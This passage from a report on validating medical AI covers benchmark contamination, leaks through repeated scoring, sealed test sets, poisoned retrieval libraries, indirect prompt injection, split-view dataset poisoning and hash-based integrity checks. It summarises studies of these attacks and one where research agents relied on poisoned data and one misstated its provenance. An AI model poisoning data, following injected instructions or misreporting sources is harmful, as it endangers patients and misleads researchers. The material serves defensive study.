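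A language model generated the first scores, and three researchers then reviewed and adjusted them. They used only public documents, so a precaution that nobody had written down would have counted as missing. The finding is about precautions against leaks and doesn't show that models had trained on all 49 benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues suggest date cutoffs and canary strings as precautions. A canary string is a unique run of characters placed in a benchmark's files so that AI developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. It works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions to other websites also copy the string.

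Developers can also search their training data for passages that match test questions word for word, but this misses reworded versions. *Soft contamination* searched the training text of Olmo 3, a language model, for passages equivalent in meaning to the problems in two programming tests, and found them for 76% of the problems in one and all of those in the other. In controlled experiments, training on such passages raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. None of this work involved medical questions, but they are no harder to reword.

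Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of memorisation, such as a lower score on cases published after the training data ended. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on cases from online medical communities and found that 84% did worse on the later cases. *LiveClin* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points lower on newer ones.

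Both papers acknowledge that changes in medicine could also explain the lost performance. A model whose training ended in 2024 can't have learned a guideline from 2025. Yan and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, because letting models look up medical sources recovered much of the lost performance. If the models had done well on older cases mainly by having memorized the answers, looking up medical facts would probably have helped less.

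Programming problems don't go out of date in the same way. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a coding website and none of ten recent ones. That gap is harder to explain without memorisation, though the test involved only 20 problems.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another AI model judged whether each attempt matched the original. The strongest models succeeded about one time in four, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions before.

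However, the models' accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their high scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the method can err in both directions. A model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive answer choices, and it may have trained on a question that it fails to reconstruct. The test format had a much larger effect. When the researchers removed the answer choices and asked for a written answer, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

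Public medical images also end up in training data. *Deep learning performance on MRI prostate gland segmentation* (Thimansson, Baubeta and colleagues, 2024) tested two FDA-cleared commercial products that outline the prostate on MRI scans. One product's early training data included images from two public competitions, PROMISE12 and ProstateX. The organisers of a later competition reused ProstateX images, so anyone who tested that product on the later competition's data might unknowingly have tested it on its own training images.

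Training on public images is fine as long as nobody then uses them as a test. Thimansson and colleagues tested two products on scans, new to both, from 123 patients at seven hospitals. The products' outlines agreed with an expert's about equally well, and about as well as competition entries typically had. In this case, exposure to public data doesn't seem to have hidden a weak product.

### Repeated testing on the same cases

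Information can leak even if the developers never see a case. Each time a company changes its classifier and retests it on the same hidden set, the company learns something from the score about which changes suit those particular patients.

A classifier can reach a target score by luck alone. One with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 13% chance of catching at least 85 of 100 pneumonia patients. If a company tests five equally good versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 85% is about 50%. With 20 versions, it is about 94%. Versions of one product tend to miss the same patients, so the real chances would be lower, but they would still rise with each version tested.

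A company that can submit a list of answers and receive an exact accuracy figure could work out every label in the test set. If it changes one answer and the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if the score goes down, the old one was. Repeating this for each of 1,000 X-rays would take 1,001 submissions, including the original list.

Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and published only the strongest result. Users keep writing new prompts for the site, but Meta could benefit from this selection without any version having memorised prompts. Some versions were presumably better than others, but publishing the highest of 27 scores also favours versions that scored well by chance.

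### Training on the answers

A developer can also train on the test cases deliberately. This can be hard to distinguish from accidental contamination, because the developer can claim not to have known what was in the training data. If someone has poisoned the test cases, training on them can also plant a backdoor in the model, as the BenchDoor experiments showed.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines how to detect such leaks. NOHARM is a benchmark that measures how often an AI system's medical advice could harm a patient. Its 1,100 tasks consist of 100 cases, which physicians reconstructed from real requests for specialist advice at Stanford, and ten altered versions of each. Specialists rated the possible actions in each case, and software compares a system's advice with those ratings.

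The researchers made 30% of the benchmark public in June 2026 and kept 70% private. They then built two systems to exploit the public part:

- They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, the public cases and the experts' recommendations along with each new case, and told it to use those recommendations where they applied.
- They trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples, going through them four times.

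Neither system had access to the private cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, although the paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap. None of the other models the researchers evaluated showed this pattern, and models' scores on the public and private cases were closely correlated (0.95).

The experiment shows that comparing public and private scores can expose a system that has memorised the public cases and little else, but the comparison is less informative about milder cheating. If a developer mixed the public cases into a much larger training set, the model might gain only a few points, which could look like chance. A developer who had also obtained the private cases would score well on both parts, with no gap between them.

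The clean results for the other models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tested some of those models before releasing the public cases, when developers could not yet have trained on them. The comparison will become more useful as newer models appear.

### Sealed test sets and where the system runs

The organisation that holds a sealed test set reveals the scores but not the cases. NIST has long tested facial recognition software this way. Truong and colleagues explain that NIST runs all vendors' software on the same hidden data and often keeps that data secret even after the evaluation.

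How well withholding test data prevents leaks depends on what developers still receive. The organisers of MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, release the test questions but withhold the answers, and they score the answers that developers submit. A determined developer could pay doctors to answer the questions and then train on the results. Researchers can also avoid the withheld test set. Nananukul and Kejriwal used MedMCQA's validation questions because their answers are public, so withholding the test answers did not protect the scores they reported.

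NOHARM's organisers withhold the private cases, but they have to send them to each system to test it. According to ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a developer provides a web address for its model, and the organisers' software sends the full text of each case there. The developer could save the cases as they arrive. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind the clinical search products in their study for connections that would retain no data, but an outsider can't easily check that a company has kept such a promise.

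In the strongest arrangement, the developer hands over the finished model, and the data holder runs it on its own server with no internet connection and releases only the score. The cases stay with the data holder, which also protects patients' privacy. The data holder can keep the exact version of the model it tested so that someone can repeat the test later.

The disadvantage is that the developer has to trust the data holder with its product. This is reasonable for a small X-ray classifier, but the owner of a large commercial language model might refuse to hand it over, and few hospitals have the computers to run one.

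### Limiting and refreshing the tests

None of these arrangements prevents leakage through repeated scores, so the data holder also has to limit submissions. In the example above, allowing five attempts instead of 20 would reduce a weak product's chance of passing from 94% to 50%, and allowing one would reduce it to 13%. Rounding the scores also helps, because changing a single answer would then rarely change the published score. A company could evade a limit by submitting under several names, so the data holder has to know who is behind each submission.

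Kaggle's competitions use two sets of test cases. Competitors see their scores on one set while they develop their models, and a hidden set decides the final ranking. Overfitting to the first set therefore won't help them on the hidden one.

Another approach is to keep replacing the cases. LiveMedBench's software collects new ones every week from websites where verified physicians answer medical questions. A model can't have memorised a case that first appeared after its training data ended. But later models may train on those websites, so each case is useful only for a limited time.

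New cases also need new reference answers, and checking those takes a lot of work. Yan and colleagues relied mostly on AI models to check their 2,756 cases, while two physicians reviewed a sample of 50. For the pneumonia classifier, replacing 100 diseased patients at 10% prevalence would take another 1,000 X-rays, each with its own reference standard. Scores from different months also aren't directly comparable, since a product might do better only because its cases were easier. To compare two products fairly, the data holder has to run both on the same new set.

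The reusable-holdout method, which computer scientists proposed in 2015, lets developers test against one hidden set many times while revealing little about it. Suppose a new version of the classifier has a sensitivity of 88% on the tuning data. A program compares this with its sensitivity on the hidden set. If the two figures are within a set tolerance, say four percentage points, the program reports only the tuning figure, so the company learns little except that its result holds up.

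If the hidden figure is much lower, say 80%, the program reports that figure with a small random error added. It also varies the tolerance slightly at random. This randomness obscures any one patient's effect, so the company can't work out individual labels by changing one answer at a time. Each time the program reports a hidden figure, it uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the data holder has to retire the set.

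This method works best with a large hidden set. With only 100 pneumonia patients, chance already shifts the measured sensitivity by about four points either way, and the extra randomness would leave little useful information. The method is also too imprecise to decide whether a model passes a final test. A company might be told that its model's sensitivity is 88% when it is only 84.5% on the hidden set, below a required 85%.

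### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Sealing a test set makes its errors harder to find. Ye and colleagues had access to MedCalc-Bench's questions and answers, so they could estimate that at least 27% of the answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. If its creators had sealed the test, developers would have seen only disappointing scores and might have blamed their models. Outsiders were also able to find the duplicated brain scans and conflicting cancer labels described earlier because they could download the images.

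Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the test's owner keeps the content private, including the questions, answers and scoring rules, but publishes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this to the SAT, the US college admissions test, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

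Some people want complete openness. They think that hiding anything gives an advantage to those with privileged access, and that the way to deal with contamination is to keep adding new questions. Others would keep almost everything secret, because they think a test that models can memorise is worthless however many people have inspected it.

An outsider could tell from a published design that a pneumonia test included nobody over 80, or that one hurried radiologist had set the reference standard, but not that a particular patient's label was wrong. This is a serious gap for medical products, since a few wrong labels can determine whether a product passes.

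Keeping test data secret also requires trusting whoever holds it. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and also ranks models on its own hidden tests. Even if the company acts honestly, its training data could resemble its tests and give its customers an advantage. The same could happen if a company sold chest X-rays for training and also ran a hidden test on X-rays from the same hospitals.

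Partial publication reduces the problem. Outsiders can examine NOHARM's public cases, and if they found many mistakes there, they would have good reason to suspect the private cases, which went through the same process. A data holder could also publish the whole set after retiring it. Outsiders could then correct old results, but too late to affect products that had already passed. Sometimes publication isn't possible at all. HELM, a benchmark that normally publishes everything, withholds some medical items to protect patients' confidentiality.

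The other option is to let independent specialists examine the sealed cases under a confidentiality agreement. This is probably the best choice for a test that decides whether a product reaches patients. The manufacturer has a strong incentive to exploit any case it can see, and the FDA asks manufacturers to sequester their test data. But keeping the cases sealed doesn't show that the labels are right, so someone with no stake in the result needs to check them, preferably before the first product is tested.

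## Other resources that a validation result depends on

A validation score also depends on resources outside the dataset, so it can be wrong even when a company has secured its validation cases and had independent experts check every label. Some of these resources, such as the program that counts correct answers, affect the test. Others, such as a library of treatment guidelines, are part of the product and can change after the product passes validation.

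Researchers have run experiments on poisoned medical libraries and measured how linked data changes, but concerns about scoring code and diagnosis codes are based on reasoning about what could go wrong. None of the experiments involved a real attack on a product in clinical use.

| Resource | What it does | How corruption could change the result | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing and scoring code | Prepares the cases and calculates the score | Hard cases disappear, or misses count as detections | The company, plus outside programmers |
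| Diagnosis-code mapping | Turns hospital codes into labels | Patients move between the diseased and healthy groups | The hospital or company |
| Pretrained model | Gives developers a starting point | The product inherits hidden faults | Another company or a research group |
| Retrieved documents | Supply facts for a language model's answers | Right answers become wrong | Medical publishers and whoever maintains the library |
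| Automated grader and rubric | Mark written answers | Wrong answers earn credit | The test's owner and the grader's developer |
| Linked dataset | Lists web addresses where users can download cases | New images arrive under old labels | The owners of the websites |
| Outcome records | Show what happened to patients after release | Missed cases disappear | Hospitals, registries and the vendor |

### Code, diagnosis codes and pretrained models

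Faults in preprocessing or scoring code can have the same effect as tampering with the cases. If the preprocessing program can't open six of the X-rays that the weak pneumonia classifier misses, and skips them without a warning, the classifier passes as if someone had deleted those patients. It also passes if it returns no answer for five of the patients it misses and the scoring code counts a missing answer as a flag. Running the same programs again would give the same wrong figure.

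Companies rarely write all of this code themselves. They use packages from outside programmers, and some build tools automatically download the latest version. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) explains that Maven Central, a software repository, lets whoever controls a web domain publish packages under the matching name. Someone who bought an expired domain could therefore release a malicious update to a trusted package. In a similar attack, someone bought the maker of a popular plugin for WordPress, the website software, and published new versions containing a backdoor. Neither example involves medical software, but a validation script that downloads its packages the same way has the same weakness.

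Hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes, and researchers often use them to label patients. A mapping lists which codes count as pneumonia. Suppose a validation dataset has 100 patients with pneumonia and 900 without, and someone leaves the codes for viral pneumonia, which 20 of the 100 have, off the list. The classifier detects 12 of these 20 patients and 68 of the other 80. The mapping labels all 20 as healthy, so measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 68 / 80 = 85%. The 12 correct detections now count as false alarms, but specificity falls only from 90% to 818 / 920 = 88.9%. Every diagnosis in the hospital's records is still correct, so an auditor would have to examine the mapping to find the fault.

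Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained and adapt it to their own task. The adapted model can inherit the original's faults, including backdoors that ordinary test cases don't trigger. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in the training data made models give more harmful answers, although the models could still do well on common benchmarks. If a product sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, that company may be able to change the model after the test.

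### When someone replaces a guideline

Some medical question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a library for passages related to the question and a language model uses them to write an answer. This lets a hospital add new guidelines without retraining the model. But *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) notes that the benefit of retrieval varies widely with the choice of library and search method, so a validation result applies to the model, library and search method together.

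Suppose a hospital tests such a system on 500 questions and requires 85% of its answers to be right. The system gets 450 right, or 90%, and passes. Fifty of the questions concern drug doses for patients with kidney disease, and it gets 45 of those right.

A month later, someone replaces the kidney guideline in the library with a copy that gives dangerously high doses. The system follows the new copy and would now get only five of the 50 questions right. Its overall score would be 410 / 500 = 82%, a fail. At a kidney clinic where 60% of questions concerned these doses, it would answer only about 42% correctly.

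The hospital's report still gives the score as 90%. The model, questions, reference answers and scoring code have not changed, so checking those files would reveal nothing. The report accurately describes the system the hospital tested, but staff now use a different one.

Repeating the test would show a drop in the score but not its cause, because guidelines also change for good reasons. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) compared 379 pairs of earlier and later guideline versions and found 1,709 meaningful changes to recommendations across 308 of the pairs. If a medical society lowered the recommended doses and the hospital updated its library, the system's answers could be right and still disagree with the old reference answers, and the score would also fall to 82%.

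Conversely, if the society changes its advice but nobody updates the library or the reference answers, the system still scores 90% while giving outdated doses. To interpret any of these scores, the hospital needs to know which version of the guideline was in the library and which one the reference answers follow.

A model may not follow a replacement guideline as closely as in this example. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that models sometimes keep using outdated knowledge from training and sometimes rely too heavily on flawed text.

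### Experiments on poisoned medical libraries

To corrupt an answer, an attacker has to get a false document into the library, get the system to retrieve it and get the model to base its answer on it. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two steps together on systems that look up medical images similar to a patient's and read the accompanying text.

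The researchers assumed that the attacker could add entries to the library and had seen a sample of its contents, but didn't know what users would ask. They grouped the sample into 40 clusters of similar images and made one poisoned entry for each. Tiny pixel changes made the search software treat each poisoned image as similar to the centre of its cluster, so that many different queries would retrieve it. The researchers then used GPT-5 to make subtle changes to the accompanying reports, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" or extending the time until a follow-up scan.

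They tested five models on five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each library, but they lowered performance by an average of 8.78%. The drop was larger on some tasks. For example, GPT-5's score for classifying colorectal tissue averaged 92% with clean libraries and fell to 77% in one poisoned system. These scores are rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

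Yang and colleagues also tried seven filters on one X-ray collection. Without a filter, a poisoned entry was the closest match for 32.6% of queries and among the five closest for 75.9%. Removing entries whose image and text matched poorly lowered the second figure the most, to 57.9%, while the other six filters left it above 70%. When two doctoral students in medicine searched 200 reports for two poisoned ones, their average F1 score was only 0.09 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned reports a reader finds with the share of flagged reports that are actually poisoned.

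In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) skipped the retrieval step and measured how false passages affect a model's answers. They had a language model write passages supporting particular wrong answers to medical exam questions. Some passages presented outdated guidelines, while others reversed a warning about who should not take a drug or made one disease look like another. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% when a system treated these passages as reliable.

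That is a much larger drop than Yang and colleagues found, partly because every question came with a poisoned passage. If the system retrieved one for only 10% of questions, accuracy would be about 0.9 × 85.7% + 0.1 × 33.3% = 80.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then compared several defences. Astute RAG checks retrieved text against information the model learned in training, and InstructRAG has the model write out how the text supports an answer. The researchers' own method, Med-TrustRouter, collects answers from five procedures, one of which ignores the retrieved text. It keeps the answer produced without the retrieved text unless another looks reliably better or a second model rates the text as trustworthy.

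| Accuracy | Poisoned passages | Poisoned reasoning, harder questions | Genuine research abstracts | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside text | 86.4% | 68.0% | 48.1% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.7% | 21.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 65.0% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 54.6% | 72.2% | 78.0% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% |

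Ordinary retrieval did badly on poisoned passages even though its instructions included a warning that the evidence might be outdated or unsafe. Astute RAG handled those passages well but lost much of the benefit of genuine evidence. InstructRAG did well on both but failed on many of the harder questions that came with a misleading chain of reasoning. Med-TrustRouter had no comparable weakness, but it averaged less than one point above InstructRAG, a difference that could be due to chance. It also needed about six model calls per question and still changed 4.0% to 12.9% of initially correct answers in the poisoned tests.

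The results may overstate how well these defences would protect a hospital. Med-TrustRouter was trained on the same families of attack it was tested against, and it depends on a second model that could fail to detect a new kind of attack. The answering model could also answer most of the poisoned questions correctly without the retrieved passage, so ignoring the passage was usually safe. Ignoring it would be much less safe if a guideline had recently changed and the model had been trained only on the old version, which is when retrieval is most useful.

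A low attack success rate can also be misleading. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which concerns building rules, points out that researchers usually count a refusal to answer as a failed attack. A defence that refused 95 of 100 questions would therefore have a low attack success rate even though it would be useless. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), also outside medicine, found that a defence can prevent some of the attacker's answers while introducing others, without reducing the total. Hospitals therefore need to know how many correct answers a system gives with the defence on, both with and without poisoned documents.

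Attackers can also put instructions to the model in text it may retrieve, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a web page or clinical note might include a hidden command to recommend a particular drug. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data, and recommends checking where retrieved content came from.

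### Automated graders

A program can easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but written medical advice is harder to score. Many tests use another language model to score the advice against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. This grader partly serves the purpose that a reference standard serves for X-rays.

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. The grader accepts 98% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a score of (392 + 20) / 500 = 82.4%. The grader's developer then releases a more lenient version that accepts 40% of the wrong answers. The same 500 answers now score (392 + 40) / 500 = 86.4%, which is above a pass mark of 85%. Editing the rubric can have a similar effect. If someone deletes the line requiring a warning about allergies, a system that never gives the warning no longer loses marks for omitting it.

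*MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system tested on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional. It proposes having several systems' answers independently regraded to separate real improvements from effects of the grader. Zhang and colleagues' work gives some evidence of how often AI judges make mistakes. At least two of three AI judges had to approve each poisoned passage. A medically trained reviewer then examined 196 approved passages and decided that 13 (6.6%) actually supported the right answer. This was only one person's opinion, but an error rate of that size could easily change whether a product passes.

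### Datasets fetched by web link

Some datasets list a web address and a label for each image instead of including the images themselves. Their creators may lack the right to copy the images or the money to store them. The owner of each website therefore controls what later users of the dataset will download. *DermINO* (2025), an AI model for skin disease, used 95,999 images that its developers collected from the addresses in a dataset called LESION 130k.

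Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could alter a dataset that is distributed as a list of web addresses. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. The buyer can put a new image at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will receive that image with the original label. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the person who labels the data and the person who later downloads it see different images at the same address.

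Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or roughly 40,000, of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on such a dataset.

If a validation set is distributed as links to images, whoever controls an image's address can replace the image. Researchers have studied this weakness in training data, but it also applies to linked validation sets, which are much smaller. An attacker could replace a few pneumonia X-rays that the model misses with obvious cases. This is harder than editing a spreadsheet, because the attacker would have to control the addresses of those particular images.

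Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, so that users can check that they have received the original. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the researchers supplied patches so that the most popular download program could do the check. The main drawback of the check is that harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash. If users discard every mismatch, they lose genuine cases, and the remaining cases may no longer be typical.

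The researchers also described an attack on collections that copy public websites at predictable times. Someone could insert false information into Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. Volunteers might correct the page within minutes, but the copy would keep the error. A medical system that used that copy as its reference library could then retrieve the error.

Linked data also decays without an attacker. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a collection of disaster photographs from its links and had to guard against incomplete downloads and error pages saved as images. Its software replaced dead links with others from the list until it had exactly 100,000 images. This is sensible for training, but two teams that built a validation set this way at different times could test their products on different cases without knowing it.

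Changes in linked content are hard to measure because websites often return an error message or an advertisement with the code that normally means success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) studied web pages cited as evidence for particular claims. Of the pages that had supported the claim in 2023 and still seemed to work, 21.9% appeared to have changed silently, but only 5.8% did once the researchers excluded unusable responses. Counting error pages and other substitutes as dead links raised the share of dead links from 11.8% to 16.0%. A simple automatic check would therefore overstate how many pages had changed and understate how many had disappeared.

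A 2016 study cited in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) found a much higher rate of change, with over 75% of web references in scholarly papers pointing to content that had changed since the citation. That figure probably includes many harmless edits.

Storing the files in one place avoids dead links but makes users depend on the host's security. Hugging Face, a popular host for models and datasets, disclosed a break-in in July 2026, although a breach does not by itself mean that anyone changed the data.

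### Poisoned datasets and research agents

Researchers increasingly use AI agents, programs that can search the web, download data and analyse it with little supervision. If a company asks an agent to find an outside dataset and test the company's classifier on it, the agent chooses the validation data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this kind of choice by uploading an altered copy of a public dataset.

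The researchers chose five nonmedical topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, they made one altered dataset that contradicted a finding and another that exaggerated it, with a misleading description attached. They then asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research the topic without mentioning any dataset. The altered data was private, but the researchers made it look public to the agents.

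Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset 84% of the time. In 49.6% of runs, the final report presented poisoned findings without caveats or any sign that the agent had noticed a problem. This happened in 62% of runs with Gemini, 55% with Claude and 31% with Codex. Agents flagged a problem in 6% of runs and usually attributed it to an honest mistake.

Asking for a more critical analysis reduced the share of poisoned conclusions from 61% to 27%, but the agents didn't become reliably better at recognising bad data. They downloaded such data less often, or dropped it because it didn't suit their chosen method. Sometimes an agent made the data seem more trustworthy than its description did. One claimed that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, one whose plan the researchers had published in advance.

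Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, 150 for each defence and 150 with neither. The first instructed the agent to behave like a rigorous scientist, but the attacker still fully succeeded in 16.7% of those runs. The second added an audit of each dataset, in which the agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, signs of its popularity, statistical oddities, disagreements with related datasets and evidence of deliberate manipulation.

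With the audit, the attacker never fully succeeded in 150 runs, and agents detected the poisoning in 77% of runs. The agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of runs. Zero successes in 150 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%, and the attacker had not tried to defeat the audit. An attacker who knew about the audit could create fake accounts to make a dataset look popular, or make the false values more statistically realistic. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, but a hospital with an unusual group of patients might have no related dataset to compare against.

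### Outcome records after release

Once a product is in use, hospitals can compare its outputs with what later happened to patients. The records of those outcomes act as a new reference standard, and errors in them can make a failing product look sound. Deleting the records of patients whose condition the product missed raises its measured sensitivity, just as deleting them from the validation data does.

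Outcome records can make a classifier look more accurate than it is even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have pneumonia and the classifier catches 800. If 100 of the 200 it missed are diagnosed at other hospitals and nobody reports those diagnoses back, measured sensitivity is 800 / 900 = 88.9% instead of 80%. The records can also repeat the classifier's mistakes. If a radiologist accepts the classifier's wrong finding that an X-ray is clear, and the hospital uses her report as the outcome, the missed case is recorded as a correct result.

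In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that data collected for monitoring often can't support claims about which system performs better. Their case study is US crash reports on self-driving cars. The reports may be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. The data also doesn't include how far each company's cars drove, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road.

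Incident reports about medical AI can also mislead. If one product generates 30 reports from 300,000 scans and another generates 10 from 50,000, the second has fewer reports but twice the rate. Even the rates would be hard to compare if one hospital encouraged staff to report every problem and the other didn't. A change in reporting rules or diagnosis codes could also make a product suddenly appear to improve or deteriorate.

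The organisation with the best data often has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues give the example of the self-driving car company Waymo, whose mileage data allowed an analysis to compare its crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers. Public crash databases alone would not have been enough. A medical AI vendor may likewise be the only organisation that knows how many scans its product has read across all its customers. Lin and colleagues don't consider such evidence invalid, but they want companies to explain how they collected it and, where feasible, let independent researchers repeat the analysis.

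## Checking that a dataset has not been changed

If a validation file stores its labels as 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, someone can change a 1 to a 0 without altering the file's name or length. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with one taken before the edit will reveal the change. This check is mathematically well established and takes very little computation, but nobody appears to have measured how often it catches tampering with clinical validation data. Newer ways of proving that a company ran an evaluation as it claims are mostly prototypes, and their developers have not tried them on clinical validation sets.

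### Building the check

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that shares it. The company with the pneumonia classifier could use it as follows:

1. Hash each of the 1,000 X-rays, the label file and the scoring script. (It should treat the frozen model and any other dependent resources the same way, but three kinds of file are enough for an example.)
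2. List the 1,002 hashes in a manifest, next to each file's name and folder.
3. Sign the manifest. The data manager creates the signature with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.
4. Timestamp the signature. An outside service receives it, adds the time and signs the two together. Without this step, the company could change the labels after a bad result, sign a new manifest and backdate it.
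5. Store the manifest where people who can edit the data can't edit it. One of the hospitals that supplied the X-rays could keep a copy.
6. Recompute every hash before each evaluation and compare it with the manifest.

Suppose the company does this in March, and in May someone changes patient 87's label from 1 to 0. The company repeats the check in June. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

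| File | Hash in the March manifest | Hash in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xray_0001 | 3fa1…c20e | 3fa1…c20e | Match |
| The other 999 X-rays | … | … | All match |
| Label file | 9c04…e71b | 52d8…0a6f | Mismatch |
| Scoring script | b7e2…418d | b7e2…418d | Match |

The mismatch shows that the label file has changed, but not which label. To find it, the company needs a backup whose hash matches the one in the March manifest. Comparing the two files line by line then shows that the changed label is patient 87's. Without a backup, the company knows that the file has changed but can't restore it.

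Hashing each patient's label separately would single out patient 87, but it could also reveal the labels. There are only two possible labels, so anyone with the manifest could hash both and see which one matched. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), part of the standard for medical images, advises against unencrypted hashes of identifying details for the same reason. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and keeping the strings secret.

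Common checking programs check only the files listed in the manifest and ignore any others. If the X-rays are stored in folders named after their labels, someone could make the weak classifier pass by adding 34 copies of pneumonia cases that it detects, and every listed file would still match. The company therefore has to look for unlisted files too. It should also run the evaluation on the same read-only copy that it checked, or someone could swap a file in between.

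The manifest's location also matters. PhysioNet, a website that distributes medical research data, publishes a list of SHA-256 hashes next to the files in its *MIMIC-III Waveform Database 1.0*. This works well for catching damaged downloads. But an intruder who could replace the data on the server might be able to replace the list too, so a user worried about tampering needs a copy of the list from elsewhere.

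Some archives still use MD5, an older hash function. The Cancer Imaging Archive, for example, has a service that supplies images with their MD5 hashes. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) notes that experts no longer recommend MD5. It still catches accidental damage, but someone can create two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest supplier could therefore prepare two such files, deliver one and later substitute the other.

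### Hash trees

A plain manifest becomes unwieldy for a very large dataset. The MIMIC-III manifest is 639 MB and probably covers several million files. To verify one recording against a signature on the whole manifest, a user has to download all 639 MB.

With a hash tree, the company only has to sign and timestamp a single hash, called the root. Suppose there are four files, A, B, C and D. The company hashes each file, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get the root, which changes if any file changes.

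To verify file C, a user hashes their copy and needs only two other hashes, D's and the combined hash of A and B. From the three hashes, they can recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this arrangement to let several parties check their own results against one signature without seeing each other's. The method saves more data as the dataset grows. To verify one file among eight million, a user would need 23 other hashes, or 736 bytes.

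A hash tree also helps to locate a change. Suppose a hospital and the company each hold a copy of 1,024 files and find that their roots differ. Starting just below the root, they compare the two hashes at each level and follow the branch that doesn't match, which leads them to the altered file in ten steps without comparing every file. Both must first hash their current files, because a stored tree doesn't change when someone edits a file. Discovering a hidden edit therefore still requires reading the whole dataset.

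### Recording corrections and access

Some changes are legitimate, such as the correction for patient 412, who was labeled as not having pneumonia although the CT scan showed it. Version-control software, such as Git, keeps every version of a file and shows which lines changed. Each version's hash depends on the previous version's hash, so altering an old version changes every later hash. An administrator could still rebuild the whole history, so someone outside the company should keep a copy of the latest hash.

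Keeping old versions of a dataset lets researchers repeat earlier tests. The Imaging Data Commons, a large public archive, keeps previous releases of its images when it publishes new ones, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons (IDC) Collections*. Each version needs its own manifest. The manifest for PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.1* differs in length from the one for version 1.0.3, so a user who checked files against the wrong manifest could mistake an ordinary update for tampering.

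The company can require two people to approve each correction. For patient 412, the radiologist would propose changing the label and attach the CT report. A second radiologist, who can't see the classifier's answer, would accept or reject the change. The software would then save a new version with both names, the date and the reason, and the company would make a new manifest. The company should report the classifier's score on both versions, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the correction.

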